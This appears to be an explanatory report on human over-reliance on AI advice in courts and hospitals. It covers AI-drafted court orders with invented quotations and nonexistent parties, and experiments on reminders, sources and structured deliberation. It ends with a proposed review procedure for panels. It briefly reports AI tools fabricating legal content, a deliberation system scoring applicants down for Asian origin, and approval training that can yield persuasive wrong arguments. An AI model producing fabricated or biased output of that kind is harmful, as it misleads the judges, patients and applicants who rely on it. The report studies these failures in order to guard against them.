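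Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes an experiment with about 100 law students. Students who had used AI to summarise the legal sources later wrote better analyses without it. Everyone then used AI to revise their memos. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse, which the university interprets as a sign that AI had replaced careful thinking. Another possible explanation is that some memos scored highly at first partly through luck, and these would tend to score lower the second time whatever tool the student used. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because nobody revised without AI.

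*Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports that a GPT model working alone reached the legally correct result in every test case, while judges followed the law 52% of the time, which is a reason to take AI legal analysis seriously. An earlier experiment found that judges were more likely than law students to favour a sympathetic defendant and less likely to follow precedent. Whether judges are wrong to do this depends partly on values, since some people want them to soften harsh rules. The comparison also does not show what a judge would do after reading the AI's analysis. It might remind the judge of the precedent, or only supply respectable reasons for a decision the judge already preferred.

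Judges share the biases that make AI arguments risky. The review *Man and machine* (2026) lists controlled experiments in which judges showed confirmation bias, anchored on irrelevant numbers and responded to how a question was framed. In *Invisible judgments* (2026), US judge Dominguez Braswell argues that every ruling rests on many small judgments about framing and assumptions, which a badly designed AI tool can hide. Opening a summary with the defendant's criminal record, for example, is a judgment about framing.

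### An order about people who were not in the case

On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of the federal court in southern Mississippi issued an order, and the defendants, represented by the state's attorney general, soon reported serious errors in it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the order named plaintiffs and defendants who weren't parties, misquoted state law, made factual statements that the record did not support, and referred to four people who don't appear in the case. Wingate replaced it with a corrected version that kept the original date, removed the original from the public docket, and called the mistakes "clerical".

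Wingate gave a fuller explanation in October, after Senator Charles Grassley, the committee's chairman, asked about the order. In a letter that The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes, he wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to draft the order from public information on the docket. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* adds that the draft went onto the docket before the usual review by several lawyers.

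The clerk, the lawyers who normally review drafts, and the judge in whose name the order took effect could each have caught the errors. Comparing the parties' names with the docket would have taken minutes. Wingate attributes the failure to the skipped review. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley responds that it doesn't matter which staff member made the mistake, because judges are responsible for their orders just as lawyers are for their filings.

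The same week, another federal judge, Julien Neals of New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a securities case that contained invented quotations. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025) reports that an intern had used ChatGPT for the research. Neals wrote that the intern did this despite bans by both his chambers and the intern's law school.

Both judges then tightened their procedures. Neals put his ban in writing and added several levels of review. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to check every draft independently, and final drafts must come with printed copies of the cases they cite, according to Particle News' *Federal Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error-Filled Orders, Pledge New Safeguards*. Printed cases would expose invented quotations like those in Neals's opinion, but they would have done little to catch the wrong names and unsupported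 facts in Wingate's own order, which have to be checked against the case record.

In both cases the other side's lawyers found the mistakes. That is to the adversarial system's credit, but it also means the known cases are the ones where somebody had a reason to look and the errors were easy to prove. A lawyer can show that a quotation doesn't exist, but it is much harder to show that an AI's summary left out one side's best argument and that the judge would have decided differently after reading it.

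### Rules for courts

Courts and judicial bodies mostly advise judges to check AI output and leave decisions to humans. Pakistan's Supreme Court has told judges to verify JudgeGPT's references and preserve human oversight when they use it. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* notes that Ireland's Judicial Council cautions judges against relying on AI for legal analysis. It also reports that a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award that an AI appeared to have largely drafted.

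In the United States, Grassley called for formal rules in October 2025, but practice still varies. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges objected to Neals's ban and thought courts should embrace AI. In August 2026, Lawfare described federal judges as generally having three unsatisfactory choices: avoid the most advanced models, try them through personal accounts, or use whatever AI comes with their legal-research software. Few judges seem to use AI to draft rulings. LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that, of 112 federal judges surveyed, 30% used AI for legal research but only 1.8% used it to draft documents filed in cases.

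A low figure for drafting may be falsely reassuring, because research can influence a decision more than wording does. Britain's government has announced AI legal assistants for Crown Court judges, who try serious criminal cases. Legal Futures quotes an academic who worries that a model doing "research and case analysis" is already shaping the decision.

A separate proposal, Federal Rule of Evidence 707, concerns AI output that parties put before a US court. Expert witnesses already have to satisfy Rule 702, which requires that their testimony help the court, rest on enough facts or data, and apply reliable methods properly to the case. A party might avoid these tests by submitting a machine's conclusion with no expert to defend it. Under the draft in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, the machine's output would have to pass the same tests unless it came from a basic scientific instrument.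 LexBlog's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) describes the drafting committee's example, an AI report in a malpractice case concluding that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force and won't be soon. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026. The advisory committee on evidence discussed the comments on 7 May 2026 and chose not to advance the proposal. In June its parent committee sent the draft back for revision and further study, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The advisory committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The American Bar Association opposes the rule as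 redundant because existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis.

Even if courts adopted Rule 707, it would not apply to most AI arguments because it is about evidence. It would not cover an AI-written legal argument in a lawyer's brief or a summary that a judge's clerk generated with AI, and it would not have prevented Wingate's order.

### What keeps each profession honest

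Neither doctors nor judges get reliable feedback. A biopsy may prove a dermatologist wrong within days, but many treatment decisions never get a clear test. Judges learn of their errors mainly through appeals, which depend on whether the loser can afford one and produce another judge's opinion rather than proof of an error. Even reliable feedback may not be enough, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

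Doctors and judges also work under time pressure, which makes it tempting to accept a finished argument. The Pakistani judges decided an average of 115 cases a month and spent 16.2 hours a week on research and writing, or about 37 minutes per case. Opening every footnote in an AI's answer could take up much of that time. Richer countries have more judges per person, but their courts also have backlogs.

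Courts have a clear advantage over medicine in catching mistakes because lawyers are paid to find the ones that hurt their client. Nobody has that job when a doctor accepts an AI's diagnosis, unless the patient later sues. But lawyers see only the judge's order, not the AI memo that may have shaped it, so they can't challenge the memo directly.

Responsibility for a decision can encourage care, but it can also make deference safer for the person deciding. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 50%. Albright argues that the recommendation shielded judges from blame if a released defendant went on to commit a violent crime. These were official recommendations without AI-written arguments,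 but a persuasive rationale would presumably protect judges even more. A hospital panel that approves a drug on the advice of a system its hospital has endorsed is in a similar position. If the panel has used an unapproved chatbot, its members could be blamed for relying on it, so they have every reason to be careful or to keep quiet about it.

Judges usually have to publish their reasons, whereas a doctor may write only a short note. Because the reasons were in writing, people could spot the invented quotations in New Jersey and the names of people unconnected to the case in the Mississippi order. Written reasons also used to be evidence that somebody in the judge's chambers had worked through the case, because writing them took effort. After the experiment in Pakistan, the opinions of judges who had JudgeGPT contained more text that detection software classed as AI-generated. The losing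 party can still check an AI-written opinion for errors of fact and law, but can't tell from it whether the judge weighed the arguments before the AI wrote them up.

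## Which procedures reduce over-reliance?

After AI errors got into their rulings, two US federal judges added more reviewers. Extra review can catch mistakes, but it takes time and can overturn correct answers. A good procedure should therefore produce better decisions than people would make either alone or by always adopting the AI's answer.

The second test gets much harder to pass as AI improves, because reviewers have fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers they could change to wrong ones. Suppose a hospital panel corrects half of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is right half the time, the panel is more accurate than the AI alone as long as it changes fewer than half of the right answers to wrong ones. That limit falls to about 5.6% if the AI is right 90% of the time, and to about 2.6% if it is right 95% of the time.

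On average, people working with AI have done worse than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, and slightly larger (0.27) when the task was to choose between fixed options. People with AI still did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations.

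The outcome depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were better at the task alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which people did two tasks using the same interface and an AI that was equally accurate at both.

| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

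People who were good at recognising birds apparently also knew when to overrule the AI, but people who could hardly tell a fake review from a real one did not. The second group would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may be wrong. But the result closely matches the earlier one, which came from an almost entirely different set of studies.

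In the new data, people gained more from AI when it explained its answers, but the explanations may not have made them better at judging those answers. On decision tasks the AI was usually better than the people, so anything that made them accept more of its answers would have raised their scores.

The comparison is also a little unfair to the combinations, because researchers learn whether the panel or the AI was better only after the experiment. A panel that doesn't know whether to trust itself or the AI might reasonably choose a procedure that does nearly as well as the better of the two. If the panel knows the AI is better, however, it needs a reason to overrule the AI.

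### More sceptical or better at judging?

A procedure is useful if it makes people reject wrong recommendations more than right ones. Reducing over-reliance alone is easy, because rejecting more recommendations at random will do it. The panel from the first section, which read persuasive rationales, accepted 56 of 70 right recommendations and 12 of 30 wrong ones. If it rejected a random quarter of the recommendations it had accepted, it would accept 42 right ones and 9 wrong ones. Its over-reliance would fall from 40% to 30%, but its accuracy would also fall, from 74% to 63%.

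In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested whether three popular measures reduce over-reliance. They gave 400 online workers two difficult LSAT questions and two pictures of jars, and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in each jar. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was as likely to be bad as good, and answered again. A control group saw ordinary advice. A second group also saw a reminder to verify the information. A third saw highlights on the words the model had generated with the lowest probability. A fourth saw an argument that did not state the answer, so they had to work it out themselves.

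The table covers the LSAT questions on which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The last two columns give discrimination (d′) and the threshold for following advice (c), both calculated from the published rates.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
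| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | +0.13 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | +0.07 |

All three procedures reduced over-reliance. Highlighting did so mainly by making people more sceptical, since they followed wrong advice 18 points less often but also followed right advice 14 points less often. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance as the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. Only the reminder significantly improved this ratio. That result is fragile (p = 0.04, among many comparisons), and the reminder did not significantly improve the ratio on the jars.

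This ratio can also rise when people become more cautious without getting better at judging advice. In the jar task, leaving the answer implicit cut the share of people who moved towards bad advice from 85% to 57%, and towards good advice from 91% to 67%. The ratio rose from 1.07 to 1.18, but d′, which measures how well people tell good advice from bad, fell from 0.30 to 0.26.

None of the measures significantly changed final accuracy on either task. Across all four groups, people answered 36.0% of the LSAT questions correctly alone and 46.1% with the AI's advice. They would have scored about 50% by always adopting the AI's answer, and 62.1% by choosing the correct answer whenever either they or the AI had it. Their confidence didn't help them choose, because on the LSAT it rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the AI than after right ones.

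### Answering first, waiting and reflecting

The most common recommendation is probably to record one's own judgement before reading the AI's. People who see an answer first tend to stay close to it, and may never find out what they would have thought without it. A written first judgement also shows how much the AI changed their judgement.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer does not offer much protection by itself. Every group in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered first, and the control group still switched to the AI's wrong answers more than half the time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who gave their own diagnosis first did no better than those who saw the AI's analysis first. The AI also tended to echo what the doctors had written, which is a reason not to show it people's first judgements. Some people may also defend a wrong answer because they have written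 it down.

Delaying the AI's answer gives people time to think, but it doesn't ensure that they do. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists deliberately slow systems among the methods researchers have used to reduce reliance. Time alone seems a poor guide to how well people decide. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people took the longest with advice that left the answer implicit, while the reminder gave the best LSAT result and added hardly any time. A panel doesn't need a slow system, because the chair can hold back the AI's text until everyone has recorded a view.

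Forced reflection goes further by making people do some work before they can use the advice. The best-known experiment is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who called such measures cognitive forcing. According to Ma and colleagues, these measures reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct advice. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that people less inclined to effortful thinking over-rely more. The implicit answers on the jars are a more recent example of the same problem. People had to finish a calculation to learn what the AI recommended, and some apparently decided it wasn't worth the effort.

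### Sources and contradictions

A source gives people something to check, so it could improve their judgement rather than just make them cautious. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people and yes-or-no style trivia questions that most people get wrong. The AI was right half the time. Each person saw its answers alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, and with both. The final column averages the published figures for right and wrong answers.

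| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, while sources alone made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. But people who saw only sources did 2.6 points better than someone who accepted every answer would have, a difference within the margin of error.

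Which version is best depends on the AI. Adding an explanation to the sources gained 6.5 points when the AI was right and cost 8.7 when it was wrong. If people reacted in the same way to a better AI, sources alone would be the better choice only if the AI were right less than 57% of the time. At 90%, people who saw both would be right 74% of the time and people who saw only sources 69%, and both groups would do far worse than by accepting every answer. (People would probably trust a system more if they knew it was that good.)

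Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. Clicking may not have caused all of this difference, since more careful people may click more. Most of those who clicked were still wrong, although the sources were genuine and mostly accurate. Sources can also seem to support a wrong answer, as in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues.

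Kim and colleagues also found that people agreed with the AI less often when its explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. In one, the AI said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Because there were only three such questions and the contradictions were not randomly assigned, those questions may also have differed in other ways.

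Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions. This would require few resources, and it seems promising because seven in ten people still accepted the contradictory answers. But it wouldn't catch a consistent argument for a wrong conclusion, and training on human approval can teach models to write such arguments. Highlighting a few contradictions might even make readers trust the rest of the text.

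### Training

The evidence that training improves people's judgement of AI arguments is weak, though training appeals to organisations because they can do it once and leave everyday work unchanged. Planted errors misled the physicians in Pakistan even though they had taken a course on AI, and that trial had no untrained group for comparison. Changing what people use AI for, as training did with the Pakistani judges, may be a more realistic aim than teaching them to spot errors in a finished argument.

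Practice with feedback seems more promising than a lecture, because people could learn which kinds of questions the AI gets wrong. But general feedback may not be enough. Participants in the experiment by Jones and colleagues learned that their assistant was unreliable but often followed it anyway. Knowing it was unreliable did not give them the right answer to the next question. A panel might benefit more from practising a specific skill, such as comparing a claim with the trial it cites.

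### Discussing each part of the decision

Someone who agrees with an AI about a drug's benefits but not about its side effects usually has to accept or reject the whole recommendation. Ma and colleagues built a system, which they call Human-AI Deliberation, that lets people argue about each part separately. They tried it on applications to graduate school, each with ten attributes such as grades, test scores and the strength of the recommendation letters. It works as follows:

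1. The person uses a slider for each attribute to say how much it raises or lowers the applicant's chance of admission. The software adds these up into an overall prediction.
2. Only then does the AI show its own figure for every attribute and its overall prediction.
3. The AI summarises where they agree, ranks their disagreements, and starts with the largest by asking the person for a reason.
4. The person gives a reason or challenges the AI's view. The AI replies with patterns from past applications, such as how the applicant's grades compare with everyone else's.
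5. Either side can change its figure for that attribute, and they move on to the next one when the person is ready.
6. The person checks the overall prediction and makes the final decision.

A conventional statistical model supplies the AI's figures, and a language model (GPT-3.5) handles the conversation. The AI changes its figure for an attribute by this rule:

new figure = [(1 − U) × AI's figure + S × person's figure] / (1 − U + S),

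where U is the AI's uncertainty and S is the strength of the person's argument, both between 0 and 1. Suppose the AI thinks an applicant's grades lower the chance of admission by 20 points, and the person thinks they raise it by 10. If U is 0.4 and S is 0.6, both views get equal weight and the AI's figure moves to −5.

The language model scores the strength of an argument on nine criteria, including clarity, logic and evidence. This makes the AI responsive to arguments, but an articulate person with a wrong view can make it abandon a correct one. Eleven of the 48 people who used the system thought it changed its position too readily.

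In the experiment, 153 people who had been admitted to a US graduate programme each judged four borderline applications. One group worked alone. People in the second group made their own predictions, then saw the AI's prediction and its figure for each attribute. The third group used the full procedure.

| | AI's prediction and figures | Human-AI Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.4% | 59.8% |
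| Over-reliance | 65% | 47% |
| Under-reliance | 29% | 32% |

The gain in accuracy and the fall in over-reliance were significant, but the small rise in under-reliance was not. This looks like better judgement, not just more caution. If we treat these figures as rates of accepting right and wrong answers, d′ rises from about 0.17 to 0.54.

The procedure probably also did better than always following the AI would have, since the published figures imply that the AI was right on about half of these cases. But Ma and colleagues report no significant gain over people working alone. They had also chosen cases on which people and the AI tended to disagree. Their model was right on 80% of ordinary applications. If people had accepted and rejected its answers on those applications at the same rates as in the study, they would have been right only about 65% of the time.

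The experiment doesn't show which step helped. The third group had to form a view on every attribute, received extra data, and discussed its disagreements, and any one of these might have been enough. In their comments, 21 of the 48 said the discussion helped them see the AI's limitations. Some noticed that it marked applicants down for coming from Asia. The third group trusted the AI less than the second group did, and was less satisfied than people who worked alone. One participant found it "annoying" to have to look for evidence for their own view. A hospital might accept the extra effort and lower satisfaction for a difficult case, but not for dozens of routine ones a day.

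### What the EU will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products and systems used in sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence.

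None of this applies yet. The European Union postponed its rules on high-risk systems in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards for putting the Act's requirements into practice were late.

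The same regulation weakened a separate duty on training. Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but they must take measures to help them gain that knowledge.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes the provider responsible for making overseers aware of automation bias, even though the bias arises where people use the system and depends partly on conditions the provider doesn't control. For example, a software company can't control how much time a doctor has to review each file. Article 14 also doesn't specify how to make overseers aware of the bias, how to test whether they are aware of it, or how many of the AI's mistakes they should catch.

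Awareness does not necessarily lead to better decisions either. The reminder to verify comes closest to testing the Act's approach in these experiments, and it helped on one of two tasks. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see every time. The future standards could do more by asking providers to show, in experiments with typical users, that people reject the system's wrong answers more often than its right ones. Laux and Ruschemeier make the more modest proposal that the standards refer to the latest research on automation bias.

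### A procedure for a panel of seven

No experiment has tested a complete procedure for a panel that receives a finished AI argument. The procedure below combines the measures that seem most useful. "Tested" means that an experiment has studied the step, usually with individuals, not that it always worked.

1. The chair finds out who asked for the AI argument, what instructions the system had, and how often it has been right on similar questions. (Untested.)
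2. Each member reads the patient's file and privately records a provisional vote and three probabilities: that the drug extends life in patients like those in the trial, that the trial's results apply to this patient, and that she could tolerate the side effects. Nobody shows these to the AI. (Tested.)
3. The chair circulates the AI argument, with a source for every factual claim and a limit of two pages. (Tested for sources; the limit is inferred from experiments on the length and speed of persuasive messages.)
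4. The chair assigns each claim to two members, who compare it with its source. One member also searches for important trials that the argument leaves out. (Untested.)
5. If the treatment is irreversible, or the AI has no good record, members also read a case for the other side. (Tested.)
6. Members privately record their vote and probabilities again, before any discussion. (Inferred from experiments on group voting.)
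7. The panel discusses the question on which its probabilities differ most, then the next. Members in the minority speak first and in their own names. (Starting with the largest disagreement is inferred from Human-AI Deliberation; the speaking order is untested.)
8. Members vote. The chair records the result, the reasons, any claims that failed the check, and both earlier sets of judgements. (Untested.)

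The fourth step is there because people rarely check sources unless asked, and because seven people who each choose what to check may all choose the same claim. If an argument makes ten factual claims, seven members with three checks each can cover every claim twice. If one check exposes a false claim 70% of the time, two independent checks expose it 91% of the time. Searching for missing trials matters at least as much, because readers are worst at noticing omissions.

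Suppose three members favour the drug at first and six favour it after reading the AI argument. The record shows that three people changed their minds after reading the same text, so their votes are not three separate pieces of evidence. Without the record, six votes out of seven would look like strong agreement. The record also shows that most members think it at least 80% likely that the trial applies to this patient, while the kidney specialist says 20%. The panel discusses this disagreement first, and she explains that the trial excluded people with kidney disease, which this patient has. The final vote is five to two against. Without this discussion, the panel would have approved the drug.

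Probabilities won't settle a question that depends mainly on the patient's values, such as whether three more months of life are worth severe nausea. They can still keep people from mistaking a disagreement about facts for one about values, or the reverse.

The procedure would take several hours of each member's time, so a hospital should reserve it for decisions where a mistake would be serious and the AI isn't clearly more reliable than the panel. For routine questions on which the AI has a long and excellent record, the panel might do better to accept its answers and check a random sample of them.

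A hospital could test this with its existing records of old cases whose right answers are now known. The majority of the first private votes shows how the panel would have done alone, the AI's recommendation shows how it would have done by deferring, and the final vote shows how it did with the procedure. Only the cases in which the panel overruled the AI matter for the comparison with deference. If the panel overruled it 20 times and was right 15 times, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. If the panel was right 10 times, the procedure would have taken many hours and done no better than the AI alone.
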